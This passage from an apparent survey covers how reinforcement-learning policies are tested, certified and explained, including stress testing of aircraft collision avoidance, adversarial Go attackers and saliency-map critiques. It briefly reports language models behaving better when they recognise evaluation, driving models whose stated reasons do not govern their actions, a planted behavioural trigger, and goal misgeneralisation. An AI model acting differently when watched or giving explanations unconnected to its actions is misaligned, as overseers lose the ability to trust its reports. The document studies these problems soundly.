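In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the policies that the method deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The method gave a definite result for 88.6 per cent of policies. The search needed 152 simulated runs, while other methods needed 280 to 320.

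The formal guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest. It ensures that the chance of a policy drawn from the population being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10 per cent. If fewer than one in ten policies were unsafe, an operator could meet that limit by deploying them all. If the method deployed only half of the policies, up to a fifth of those deployed could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. The guarantee also assumes that the new policy is drawn in the same way as the 500 others. An operator who trains 20 policies and submits the one that looks best breaks that assumption through selection bias, which Jang and colleagues list among its violations.

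*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) instead makes a claim about one particular policy. It considers a buyer, such as a telephone network operator, who can send observations to a supplier's policy and receive actions but cannot look inside it. A run fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a limit on safety violations, so a policy cannot pass by stopping early. The buyer adds various amounts of noise to the observations and actions, does many runs at each setting, and calculates an exact upper limit on the failure rate. This limit, called the Clopper–Pearson limit, extends the calculation for clean records to records with failures. The settings where the limit is low enough make up the policy's certified operating domain.

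At each setting, 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90 per cent confidence that a policy's failure rate is no higher than 5 per cent. A buyer who tests many settings needs more runs at each, because every extra setting is another chance for the policy to pass by luck. If a policy's failure rate were just above 5 per cent at all 100 settings of a grid, it would still pass at about ten of them.

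Little of this work has been tested outside simulation. Jang and colleagues checked their model of the paper mill against production records, but they did not run the mill with a certified policy. GS and colleagues ensure independence by resetting the simulator and drawing fresh noise before every run, but a real radio network can't be reset this way. Curcio and colleagues, however, tested their policies on a physical cart and a physical quadrotor, with and without disturbances, and found them more robust than the established controllers they tried. They also found that policies with larger verified regions in simulation transferred better to the hardware. These results come from only two laboratory machines, but the other proposals lack this kind of evidence.

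### Whether the trials resemble use

These limits apply only to the conditions that the trials sampled. Suppose a driving policy completes 3,000 clean runs on dry roads, and 10 per cent of its use will be in rain. Its overall failure rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, because it might fail on every run in rain. If the developers had drawn the 3,000 runs at random from actual use, the limit of one in a thousand would hold overall, even if nobody had thought about rain. The limit for rain alone, based on about 300 runs, would be 1 per cent.

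Before deployment, evaluators can rarely sample trials at random from a policy's actual use. Evaluators in RoboArena choose scenes freely, which adds variety, but the trials reflect what researchers think is worth trying. Jang and colleagues specify the distribution of test conditions in a contract, with 70 per cent ordinary and 30 per cent stressful. This makes the assumed distribution explicit, but conditions in real use may still differ from it.

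Conditions of use can also change after the trials end. Other drivers may learn that a cautious car always gives way and start cutting in front of it, creating situations that did not occur in its trials. Strictly speaking, retraining the policy resets n to zero. Developers can argue that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged, but they need separate evidence for that.

Trials can also misrepresent deadlines. A simulator such as the Racetrack program waits for the network's output before it moves the car, so a late action can never cause a crash, but a real car keeps moving while the network computes. Nguyen and colleagues run policies on either a laptop beside the robot or a remote server, and measure the delay in both setups. A failure rate measured in one setup may not hold in the other, or on a slower onboard processor.

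Finally, anyone who estimates a failure rate from trials assumes that the policy behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some large language models recognised evaluations and misbehaved less when they did.

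## Searching for failures

Nearly all random trials of a good policy end without a failure, so finding failures this way takes many runs. On the slippery version of Racetrack, each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.2. Suppose a policy leaves enough room before a wall that it crashes only if braking fails eight times in a row. That happens about once in 390,000 runs. Developers who want ten crashes to study would need nearly four million random runs, but they could produce a crash in a single run if they could choose when braking fails.

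In a directed search, an algorithm controls the wind, the other traffic or the sensor noise, measures how close the policy comes to failing, and uses the result to choose more damaging conditions next time. This is usually called falsification. Manganaris and colleagues note that it finds bugs effectively but gives weaker guarantees than verification. Solvers that verify single decisions also produce counterexamples, but they need the network's weights, whereas many search methods need only a simulator in which to run the policy.

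However, complete control makes failures too easy to cause. For example, every policy crashes if the brakes never work. A useful search must therefore look for failures that are reasonably likely.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The policy under test stays fixed, and a second learner chooses a disturbance x at each step, such as a gust or another pilot's turn. A model gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance in state s. The goal is to find the disturbances that maximise

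p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T),

provided the run ends in a failure. The learner receives three kinds of reward:

- log p(x | s) at every step, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
- A large bonus if the run ends in a failure.
- Minus the "miss distance" if it doesn't. For two aircraft, this is the distance between them at their closest point.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the most probable one. Suppose one Racetrack crash requires the brakes to fail on two particular attempts out of five, and another requires them to fail on three. The first has a probability of 0.2² × 0.8³, or about 2 per cent, and the second 0.2³ × 0.8², or about 0.5 per cent. Their logarithms add up to −3.9 and −5.3, so the first crash scores higher. The miss distance helps before the search has found any crash, because it distinguishes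 a near miss from a run that was never dangerous.

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried:

1. Start the simulator from a fixed initial state.
2. At each step, usually repeat a disturbance that led to high total rewards before, with a bonus for those tried less often. Sometimes add a new random one.
3. On reaching a sequence that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random disturbances.
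4. Use the total reward to update the estimates along the path, and store the run if it is the best so far.

After a set number of runs, the algorithm returns the most probable failure it found. Because the number of runs is limited, a more probable one may exist.

The search can treat the simulator as a black box. Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so their search chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to an earlier point and engineers can replay any failure it finds.

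### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X that replaces the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large aircraft. It advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when no advisory was active. The pilots obeyed every vertical advisory exactly, with a delay of five seconds for the first and usually three for later ones.

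The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the search then chose the worst manoeuvres it could find, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate.

In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory. By the time that pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was above. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and were told to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

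The model of disturbances determines which failures count as likely. Some near-collisions required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft just before passing it. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator did not include. Designers could make the system intervene sooner in such cases, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

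The method can also compare two systems by running them side by side and rewarding runs in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues kept the ten highest-reward runs from each of 2,700 starting encounters. In 28 of these 27,000 runs, ACAS X had a near-collision that TCAS avoided, and in 39 the reverse happened. ACAS X was safer overall, but it sometimes alerted too late when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. After retraining a policy, a developer could use the same comparison to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

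### From a search back to a failure rate

A search deliberately makes failures common, so simply counting them greatly overstates how often they occur in use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failed run a weight. If P(x) is the probability of its disturbances in use and Q(x) their probability in the test, then over n runs

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the failed runs.

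Suppose a strong gust occurs in one run in 10,000, and testers raise that to half of all runs. If 100 of 1,000 test runs fail, all in gusts, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one failure in 50,000 runs.

Random trials would need about five million runs to produce 100 failures. Importance sampling requires runs drawn from a known distribution Q, so testers can't calculate a failure rate from the one path that adaptive stress testing returns. They can use what the search found to design Q, for instance by making gusts more common, and then draw new runs from Q.

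The estimate can be badly wrong if Q rarely samples some type of failure. Suppose the same policy also fails once in 10,000 calm runs, for a reason unrelated to wind. The test has only about 500 calm runs, so there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them fails. The estimate would then stay near one in 50,000, while the true rate is about one in 8,300. Nothing in the results would reveal the error, and the 100 observed failures would make the estimate look precise. Long runs can also make the estimate unreliable, because the weight of a 50-step run is a product of up to 50 ratios, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the sum.

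### Failures that no policy could avoid

Suppose a Racetrack car moves at three cells per step towards a wall across the whole track, with two free cells ahead. It needs three cells to stop, so it will crash whatever the policy does. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues argue that such a failure should not count against the policy. They call a state s a bug only if another policy would do better from it, meaning that Vπ(s), the result the policy achieves from s, is worse than V*(s), the best result any policy could achieve.

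The definition covers everything the policy does from s onwards, because checking actions one at a time can miss a fault. For example, a robot that has to leave a building might move back and forth forever between two rooms, each with its own exit. Each move could be part of a successful plan, since the robot could leave through the exit of the room it enters. But it never leaves, so both rooms are bugs.

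Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as finding an optimal plan, and people often train a policy because optimal planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore looked for faster tests that can confirm some bugs. They prove that a lower limit on the cost of a plan can't confirm a bug by itself. If a policy takes 15 steps, knowing that no plan takes fewer than 10 doesn't show that a shorter plan exists, so the tester has to find a better plan than the policy's.

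One test tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue. If the policy now reaches the goal, the original failure was avoidable. Another test passes the policy's plan to a program that tries to shorten it. In problems where every action can be undone, a solution always exists, so every failure to reach the goal is a bug.

They used fuzzing, a software-testing method that makes random changes to a program's input, to find states worth testing. Their version takes up to five random steps from a state it already has, favouring steps that lead to states where the policy needs a long plan. They applied it to learned policies in ten planning domains, using only problems that the policies could solve from the normal starting state. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks in a given arrangement, the search collected an average of 145 states per problem. The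 policy failed from about 116 of them, and all of those failures were avoidable.

Other domains gave the opposite result. In Floortile, which has dead ends, only 4.6 per cent of the states where the policy failed were solvable. Counting every failure would therefore have made the policy look far worse than it was. In the six domains where the policies failed and actions could be undone, the two-action test confirmed between 20 and 98 per cent of the avoidable failures, depending on the domain.

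### Easier versions of the same situation

Metamorphic testing is a way to test a program when nobody knows the correct output. The tester checks a relation that must hold between two outputs. For example, an addition program must give the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a).

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) test policies by comparing a situation with an easier version of it. In one test problem, a policy drives a car on a two-lane highway. If it gets through heavy traffic, it should not crash when one of the other cars is removed, because the same manoeuvres would still work. If it does crash, the tester can tell, without working out the best way to drive, that the crash was avoidable.

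The argument also works with probabilities. Let s be the harder state and t the easier one, let Pπ be the policy's probability of failure, and let P* be the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the policy fails more often from t than from s, then

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ Pπ(s) < Pπ(t).

The first step holds because t is easier, and the second holds because no policy can beat the best one. So some policy does better from t than the policy under test, which makes t a bug.

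Estimating these probabilities takes many runs. A faster version runs each situation once, using the same random seed for both so that chance events follow the same pattern. This can report a bug where there is none, because a decision that leads to a crash with one seed may be the best choice across all seeds. Eniser and colleagues report that most of the states they found this way were real bugs. Across three games, their method found thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained policies.

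The changes have to be small. A policy that copes with heavy traffic will almost certainly cope with an empty road, so removing all the other cars would reveal little. The easier version must also really be easier. In real traffic, removing one car might encourage the driver behind it to speed up, possibly making the old manoeuvres unsafe. Even then, the method misses any failure that occurs in both the easier and harder versions.

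Eniser and colleagues designed their easier versions by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to generate such tests automatically for classical planning problems, where the rules are fully known. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, includes metamorphic testing among its methods.

### Keeping the tests realistic

A search for failures can also find errors in the simulator. If the simulator lets a pedestrian jump ten metres sideways, the search may learn to make one jump in front of the car. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes two tools for testing driving systems, DeepCollision and MORLOT, that learn to change the surroundings during a run. Both needed handwritten rules to keep the scenes believable, such as a limit on how quickly the weather can change. In DeepCollision,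 changing the scene too often sometimes led to chaotic traffic. Another tool, MDPFuzz, avoids sudden changes by altering only the situation at the start of a run.

Tests on camera images have a similar problem. DeepTest adds fog or rain to a picture of the road and checks that the driving network's output stays nearly the same. The review points out that the altered picture may not mean the same thing as the original. If the fog hides the edge of the road, a different output may be correct.

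Metamorphic tests could also suit vision-language-action models. A tester could remove an irrelevant object from a cluttered table and check whether a robot arm can still pick up a cup that it picked up before. But a physical arm is too slow for a search that needs thousands of runs, so most of the search would have to happen in a simulator or a world model such as VeoEval's. Developers would then need to reproduce any failure on the real arm before attributing it to the policy.

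### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Researchers trained opponents that beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, by exploiting particular weaknesses. Because Go has exact rules, a faulty simulator can't explain these defeats. The researchers disclosed their original attack in December 2022, and KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacker's games to the program's training.

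The retrained program withstood the original attacker, but researchers soon trained another. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that the new attacker won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. With sixteen times as many visits (65,536), the attacker still won 27 per cent. A policy that has to act within milliseconds would not have time for that much search.

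In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, training against a series of newly adapted attackers, and replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another. None withstood attackers that adapted to it. The program trained on hand-constructed positions never lost to the original attacker, but further training raised that attacker's win rate from 0 to 91 per cent. The defences did increase the computation needed to train new attackers, according to *Beyond the Board*.

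These results, which appeared at a conference in 2025, show that a policy with excellent average performance can still have serious weaknesses, but not how often it would fail in ordinary use. An aircraft might never meet the conditions that a trained opponent would choose, because wind and rain don't adapt to a policy's mistakes. The Go results are a more serious warning for driving policies, since other road users can adapt.

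### When a search finds nothing

A failure found in simulation shows that the policy can fail, provided the simulation of that run is accurate. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. When adaptive stress testing found no near-collision in an encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Random sampling found no near-collisions in any of their 100 two-aircraft encounters, although one was possible in at least 18 of them.

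Engineers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting some. They might alter a policy so that it turns the wrong way in certain encounters, then check how often the search discovers the change. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the unaltered policy has a serious fault. If the search finds 90 per cent of planted faults and nothing in the unaltered policy, that chance falls to about 1.1 per cent. If it finds only 20 per cent of planted faults, the chance falls only to 8.2 per cent.

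This calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If a policy always turns the wrong way when an intruder approaches from the left, it will fail in many encounters, and almost any search will find the fault. Real faults can cause failures in far fewer encounters, as with the near-collision at 964 feet per second that Bak and Tran found by searching backwards. Planted faults should therefore include some that cause failures only in small regions.

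The search also has to adapt to the current version of the policy. Replaying old failures after a repair only shows whether the policy now handles those cases. The defended Go program would have scored perfectly on such a test, and its developers needed a new search, with enough computation to train a new attacker, to learn that it was still vulnerable.

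## Explanations and the people who read them

A search can find an encounter in which a collision-avoidance policy turns the wrong way, but the recorded path doesn't show why. If an engineer knows that the cause is a jump in the number that encodes the intruder's direction, they can search wherever that jump occurs, since similar failures are likely there. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list operators' wish for explainable policies among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems. Passengers and accident investigators also want explanations, but they have very different amounts of time to read them.

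### How to compute an explanation

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One common method blurs each small patch in turn, runs the network again and colours the patch according to how much the score of the chosen action changes. Other versions hide whole objects, or calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

Explanation methods that change one part of the input at a time can miss the reason for a decision. Suppose a car's braking score is the larger of two signals, one for a pedestrian and one for a red light, and both are at full strength. Blurring either the pedestrian or the light leaves the score unchanged, so a saliency map made this way highlights neither, although the car would drive on if both were absent.

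Reward decomposition explains a choice by its expected costs and benefits. The designer splits the reward into types, and the network learns a separate estimate for each. If Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after action a in state s, then

Q(s, a) = sum of Q_c(s, a) over all reward types c.

Suppose a car's policy must choose whether to overtake a slow lorry. It estimates 8 points for progress and −1 for collisions if the car overtakes, a total of 7. It estimates 5 and −0.2 if the car stays behind, a total of 4.8. The car overtakes because the 3 extra points for progress outweigh the 0.8 points of extra collision risk. This explanation is accurate, since the policy picks the action with the highest total. But the estimates may be wrong, and they don't show what in the image produced them.

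This explanation is contrastive, meaning it explains why the policy chose one action over another, here overtaking rather than staying behind the lorry. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes a method that also shows where the rejected action would have led. In the car example, a viewer would see both the overtaking manoeuvre and a simulation of the car staying behind the lorry.

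These methods explain single decisions. A summary instead shows how the policy acts in a few situations chosen from many, usually those where the choice of action matters most. One measure of a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

Another measure uses the gap between the best action and the average one, instead of the gap between the best and the worst. The two can differ greatly when there are many actions. Suppose a Racetrack policy's expected return is 100 points after a safe acceleration and −50 after a crash. If only one of the nine accelerations leads to a crash, the best-to-worst gap is 150 and the best-to-average gap is about 17. If eight of them do, the first gap is still 150, but the second rises to about 133. The best-to-average gap therefore distinguishes states where most actions are safe from states where few are.

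### Critical states and two driving policies

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses the best-against-average measure to help people judge policies before relying on them. It defines a state as critical if the gap between the value of the best action and the average exceeds a threshold. For example, the next action matters much more when the car in front brakes hard than on an empty motorway, where a slight turn of the wheel changes little.

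Two networks learned to steer a simulated car past slower traffic, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The first crashed once per 700 steps on average and the second once per 640. The car could steer but not brake, so some crashes were unavoidable. Although the crash rates were nearly equal, the less-trained network failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled, which a user would want to know.

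To summarise each policy, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of driving and kept the most critical tenth of the states. They sorted these into ten clusters of similar states and took the most critical one from each. They then recruited 60 participants online and split them into three groups, with everyone judging both policies. One group saw how each policy acted in its ten critical states, another watched a minute of ordinary driving, and the third saw states picked at random. Everyone then looked at pictures of traffic situations and rated how likely they would be to take control.

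Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. Trust ratings showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant, so the evidence for an effect on trust is weaker than the evidence for an effect on stated decisions to take control.

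Seeing the critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. In Lee and See's terms, the summary improved the resolution of their trust, but it may also have made them too lenient towards the worse policy. The participants judged still pictures without a deadline, which is much easier than taking over a moving car. The study also used only two policies, so the result may partly depend on this particular pair.

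Another weakness of the method is that it finds critical states from the policy's own estimates. If a network gives every action at a red light about the same score, red lights will not appear in the summary, and the user has to notice that they are missing. Huang and colleagues tested this in the game Pong with 72 participants, using summaries built to contain at most one error. A wrong action in a critical state sharply reduced trust, but leaving out an important kind of critical state did not significantly lower the ratings. Even when the summary contained no errors, almost half of the people who saw it would have taken control in a critical state like those they had seen the policy handle correctly.

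### Highlights of a game

Showing people important moments also helped them choose between Ms. Pac-Man agents. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) trained three versions of an agent for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Their algorithm simulated 50 games with each version and kept five 40-step clips around states with a large gap between the best and worst actions. Participants watched clips of two versions and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice.

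In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better player were 12 times as high with these highlights as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. If people chose correctly half the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 70 per cent of the time with the highlights. The opening clips misled participants about one pair, possibly because the best player took more risks early on. A short test drive could mislead a buyer in the same way.

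Important moments can resemble each other, so Amir and Amir also tried a version that avoids similar clips. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds of a correct choice on the hardest pair were 4.2 times as high with this version as with the original highlights. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In one comparison, people chose significantly better with highlights than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

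### Describing a policy and predicting it

Describing a policy is different from predicting what it will do. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both abilities in 124 people who had not studied AI. A learned policy played a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each decision. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the estimate for each type of reward, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

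After 14 decisions, participants described how the policy worked. The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), but its predictions were not consistently better. At three of the decisions, this group predicted worst and the control group best. Some people tried to consider everything they had seen, while control participants used simple rules such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health". Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, yet the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

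The reward bars revealed a fault that watching the game did not. The policy predicted large penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Its estimates still reflected training, when it had sometimes acted at random and hit friendly units. Only eight participants noticed, all of whom had seen the bars. Eight may be enough for a developer looking for errors, but a passenger needs an explanation that most people understand.

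### Testing the story behind a saliency map

In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known claim is that trained networks learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim for it. Saliency maps seem to support this, because they highlight the tunnel. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the claim by moving the bricks sideways. A network that aims at tunnels should respond to a tunnel wherever it is. The highlight became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right, and it also changed when they moved the ball and paddle.

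Atrey and colleagues also tested two explanations of how a network plays Amidar, a game in which the player fills in a maze while avoiding enemies. The first concerned the displayed score, which was often as salient as the player's own figure. When they altered only the displayed number, the network earned fewer points, usually because it died early, so the number did influence its play. But changes that harmed its play by very different amounts produced nearly the same saliency maps, so the score's salience gave little indication of how much the play depended on it. The second explanation was that the network attends to nearby enemies, but moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how salient they were.

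People usually don't test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Their own experiments cover three claims, two games and one training method, so they don't show that most such explanations are false. An explanation can be wrong even when the map is accurate, because the map only shows how the policy's output changes when someone alters some pixels. Blurring, one way of altering them, even produces images that the game never would. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game.

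### Whether the stated reason governs the action

Some driving policies now generate written explanations for their actions. A vision-language-action model might produce the sentence "slowing for the cyclist ahead" and then a planned path for the next few seconds. The sentence may have played no part in choosing the path, even though it is plausible and seems more direct than any other kind of explanation.

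*CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in driving models, replaces a model's stated reasons to check whether they affect its planned path. For the same scene, the testers inserted texts that called for emergency braking, a sideways turn or hard acceleration. The planned paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable effect on AlpaMayo-1.5 under any conditions, and it had a small effect on OpenREAD only without the images. The testers conclude that these models produce their reasons in parallel with the path, rather than using the reasons to choose it.

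If someone can replace a driving model's stated reason with its opposite and the planned path stays the same, the reason did not determine the path. That is true even when the model is right to ignore the new text, such as an instruction to accelerate towards a stopped car, or when the text differs from anything the model would write itself. The model's own explanation may still be informative, since the model derives both the explanation and the path from the same scene. It is least reliable when it disagrees with the path, which is when a passenger would most need it.

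*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a test that edits the image instead of inserting text. The tester removes the object named in the model's reason, then lets the model produce a new reason and a new path. If the reason named a cyclist and the car still slows down in the same way without one, the cyclist was probably not the reason. A red light could also account for the slowing, so the tester has to check for other causes. A similar test could suit a robot arm whose model gives a bottle as the reason for a detour. The tester would remove the bottle and see whether the arm still makes the detour.

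Writing out reasons can also use up time before the deadline. The delay may be worthwhile if the reasoning improves the path, but if the text doesn't affect the path, the designers could produce it afterwards or leave it out.

### Persuasion and prediction

An explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that wrong AI suggestions led people into errors whether the suggestions came as bare labels, with written reasons or with highlighted text. Knowledge of the subject offered limited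 protection. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision in 66 per cent of cases and members of the public in about 76 per cent.

These studies concern advice on single decisions rather than closed-loop policies, but they still show why a rise in trust is a poor measure of an explanation's value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 participants, designed to test whether explanations help people find the cause of an agent's failures and whether they raise trust in it. These two aims can conflict, because someone who understands why an agent fails may have good reason to trust it less.

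Defenders of explanation can reply that explanations should be judged by whether they help people predict the policy or make better choices about using it. By that measure, explanations have had some success. Critical states and highlights both helped people tell a better policy from a worse one. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), where several agents share out tasks, users learned why a task had failed and then predicted what would happen on a second map. They answered more questions correctly than users of an earlier explanation method. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a similar test, in which people predict an agent's next move without an explanation and then with one, and report whether the explanation seems invented.

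Even a false explanation can pass an easy prediction test. Suppose a car brakes whenever it detects the stripes of a pedestrian crossing, but people are told that it brakes for pedestrians. If the test includes only pedestrians on crossings and empty roads without stripes, people who believe the explanation will predict every case correctly. But they will also expect the car to brake for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars, and it won't. The test therefore has to include situations where different explanations lead to different predictions, such as an empty crossing.

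Planting a fault is another way to make the test harder. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated driver that changes its behaviour after a trigger, such as being in a certain lane near another car. Users had to work out the trigger, either by querying for clips that matched a description or by watching highlights. Only 13 people took part, eight of them with the query tool, which is too few for a reliable comparison. But the task is close to what a safety engineer does, and it has a known right answer.

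### Reading against the clock

A person reading four words a second needs three seconds to read a twelve-word sentence. In that time, ACAS Xu issues three advisories, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres. A pilot or driver can react to an arrow or a warning tone that quickly, but has no time to judge an explanation.

Even in slower tasks, reading an explanation can take more time than it saves. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) studied people who searched buildings in a simulation while a robot advised them on which armour to wear. A search in heavy armour took about seven seconds and was completely safe. A search in light armour took three seconds, but anyone who met a gunman lost another 20. Since heavy armour was always available, even perfect information could save at most four seconds per building, so an explanation that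 took longer than that to read could never save time overall. Akash and colleagues therefore designed a system that varies how much it displays according to estimates of the user's trust and workload.

Time pressure can also make people more likely to accept bad advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise, always with a short reason that people could check. Some participants saw a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. In the main experiment, with 316 participants, the results changed as follows when there was a timer:

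| Help from the AI | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown at the start | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When advice appeared at the start, people under pressure followed wrong or second-best recommendations significantly more often. They were still far more accurate than people under pressure who had no help, because most of the advice was good. An earlier experiment with 159 participants, who alternated between timed and untimed rounds, found no significant rise. After one timed round, people tended to keep working fast even without the timer. Swaroop and colleagues always showed the reason with the recommendation, so we can't tell from their results what the reason contributed.

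*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among people assessing pathology images. Their average score on an index of how far they moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. However, more time is not enough to solve the problem. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when more depended on the decision, yet tended to defer to wrong advice more often. Withholding the recommendation may help more. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which deals with medical emergencies, cites earlier evidence that people think harder about an explanation when they aren't also given a recommended decision.

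Real-time deadlines leave little time for reading, so explanations are most useful before deployment, when people can still decide where to rely on the policy. Ten critical states or five short clips take a few minutes to study. If a driver learns from them that the policy does not treat pedestrians away from crossings as critical, the driver can decide in advance to drive manually in busy streets.

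Investigators have hours or weeks after an incident, so they can test explanations of its cause. If the vehicle stored its observations, any internal memory and the exact version of the network, they can rerun the decision with one thing changed. They might remove a shadow from the camera image and see whether the car still swerves. Rounding differences or deliberate randomness may prevent an exact repeat, so they should first confirm that the unaltered recording reproduces the original action. To learn whether a different action would have prevented the crash, they also need a simulation of the road and the other vehicles.

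## Inspecting a policy's structure and behaviour

A policy can do well in every trial and still have learned the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the trained network reached it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the network usually steered the character past it to the end of the level.

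They call this goal misgeneralisation. Under new conditions, the policy keeps its skills but applies them to something other than the reward used in training. Their formal definition compares two ways to account for a recorded path τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path averaged over agents that pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over policies that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the true reward is low and, on average,

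p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In the original levels, a policy that heads for the coin scores the same as one that heads for the right-hand end, so no number of trials there could distinguish them. Scores in altered levels can also mislead, because the character may run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent managed 55.50 per cent, so the first figure is weak evidence of even partial success.

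The fault is easy to repair once someone knows about it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level handled coins placed anywhere. But the researchers exposed the fault with levels designed to reveal it, whereas an expert who inspects a policy hopes to notice such faults without knowing in advance what to change.

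### Turning a network into a decision tree

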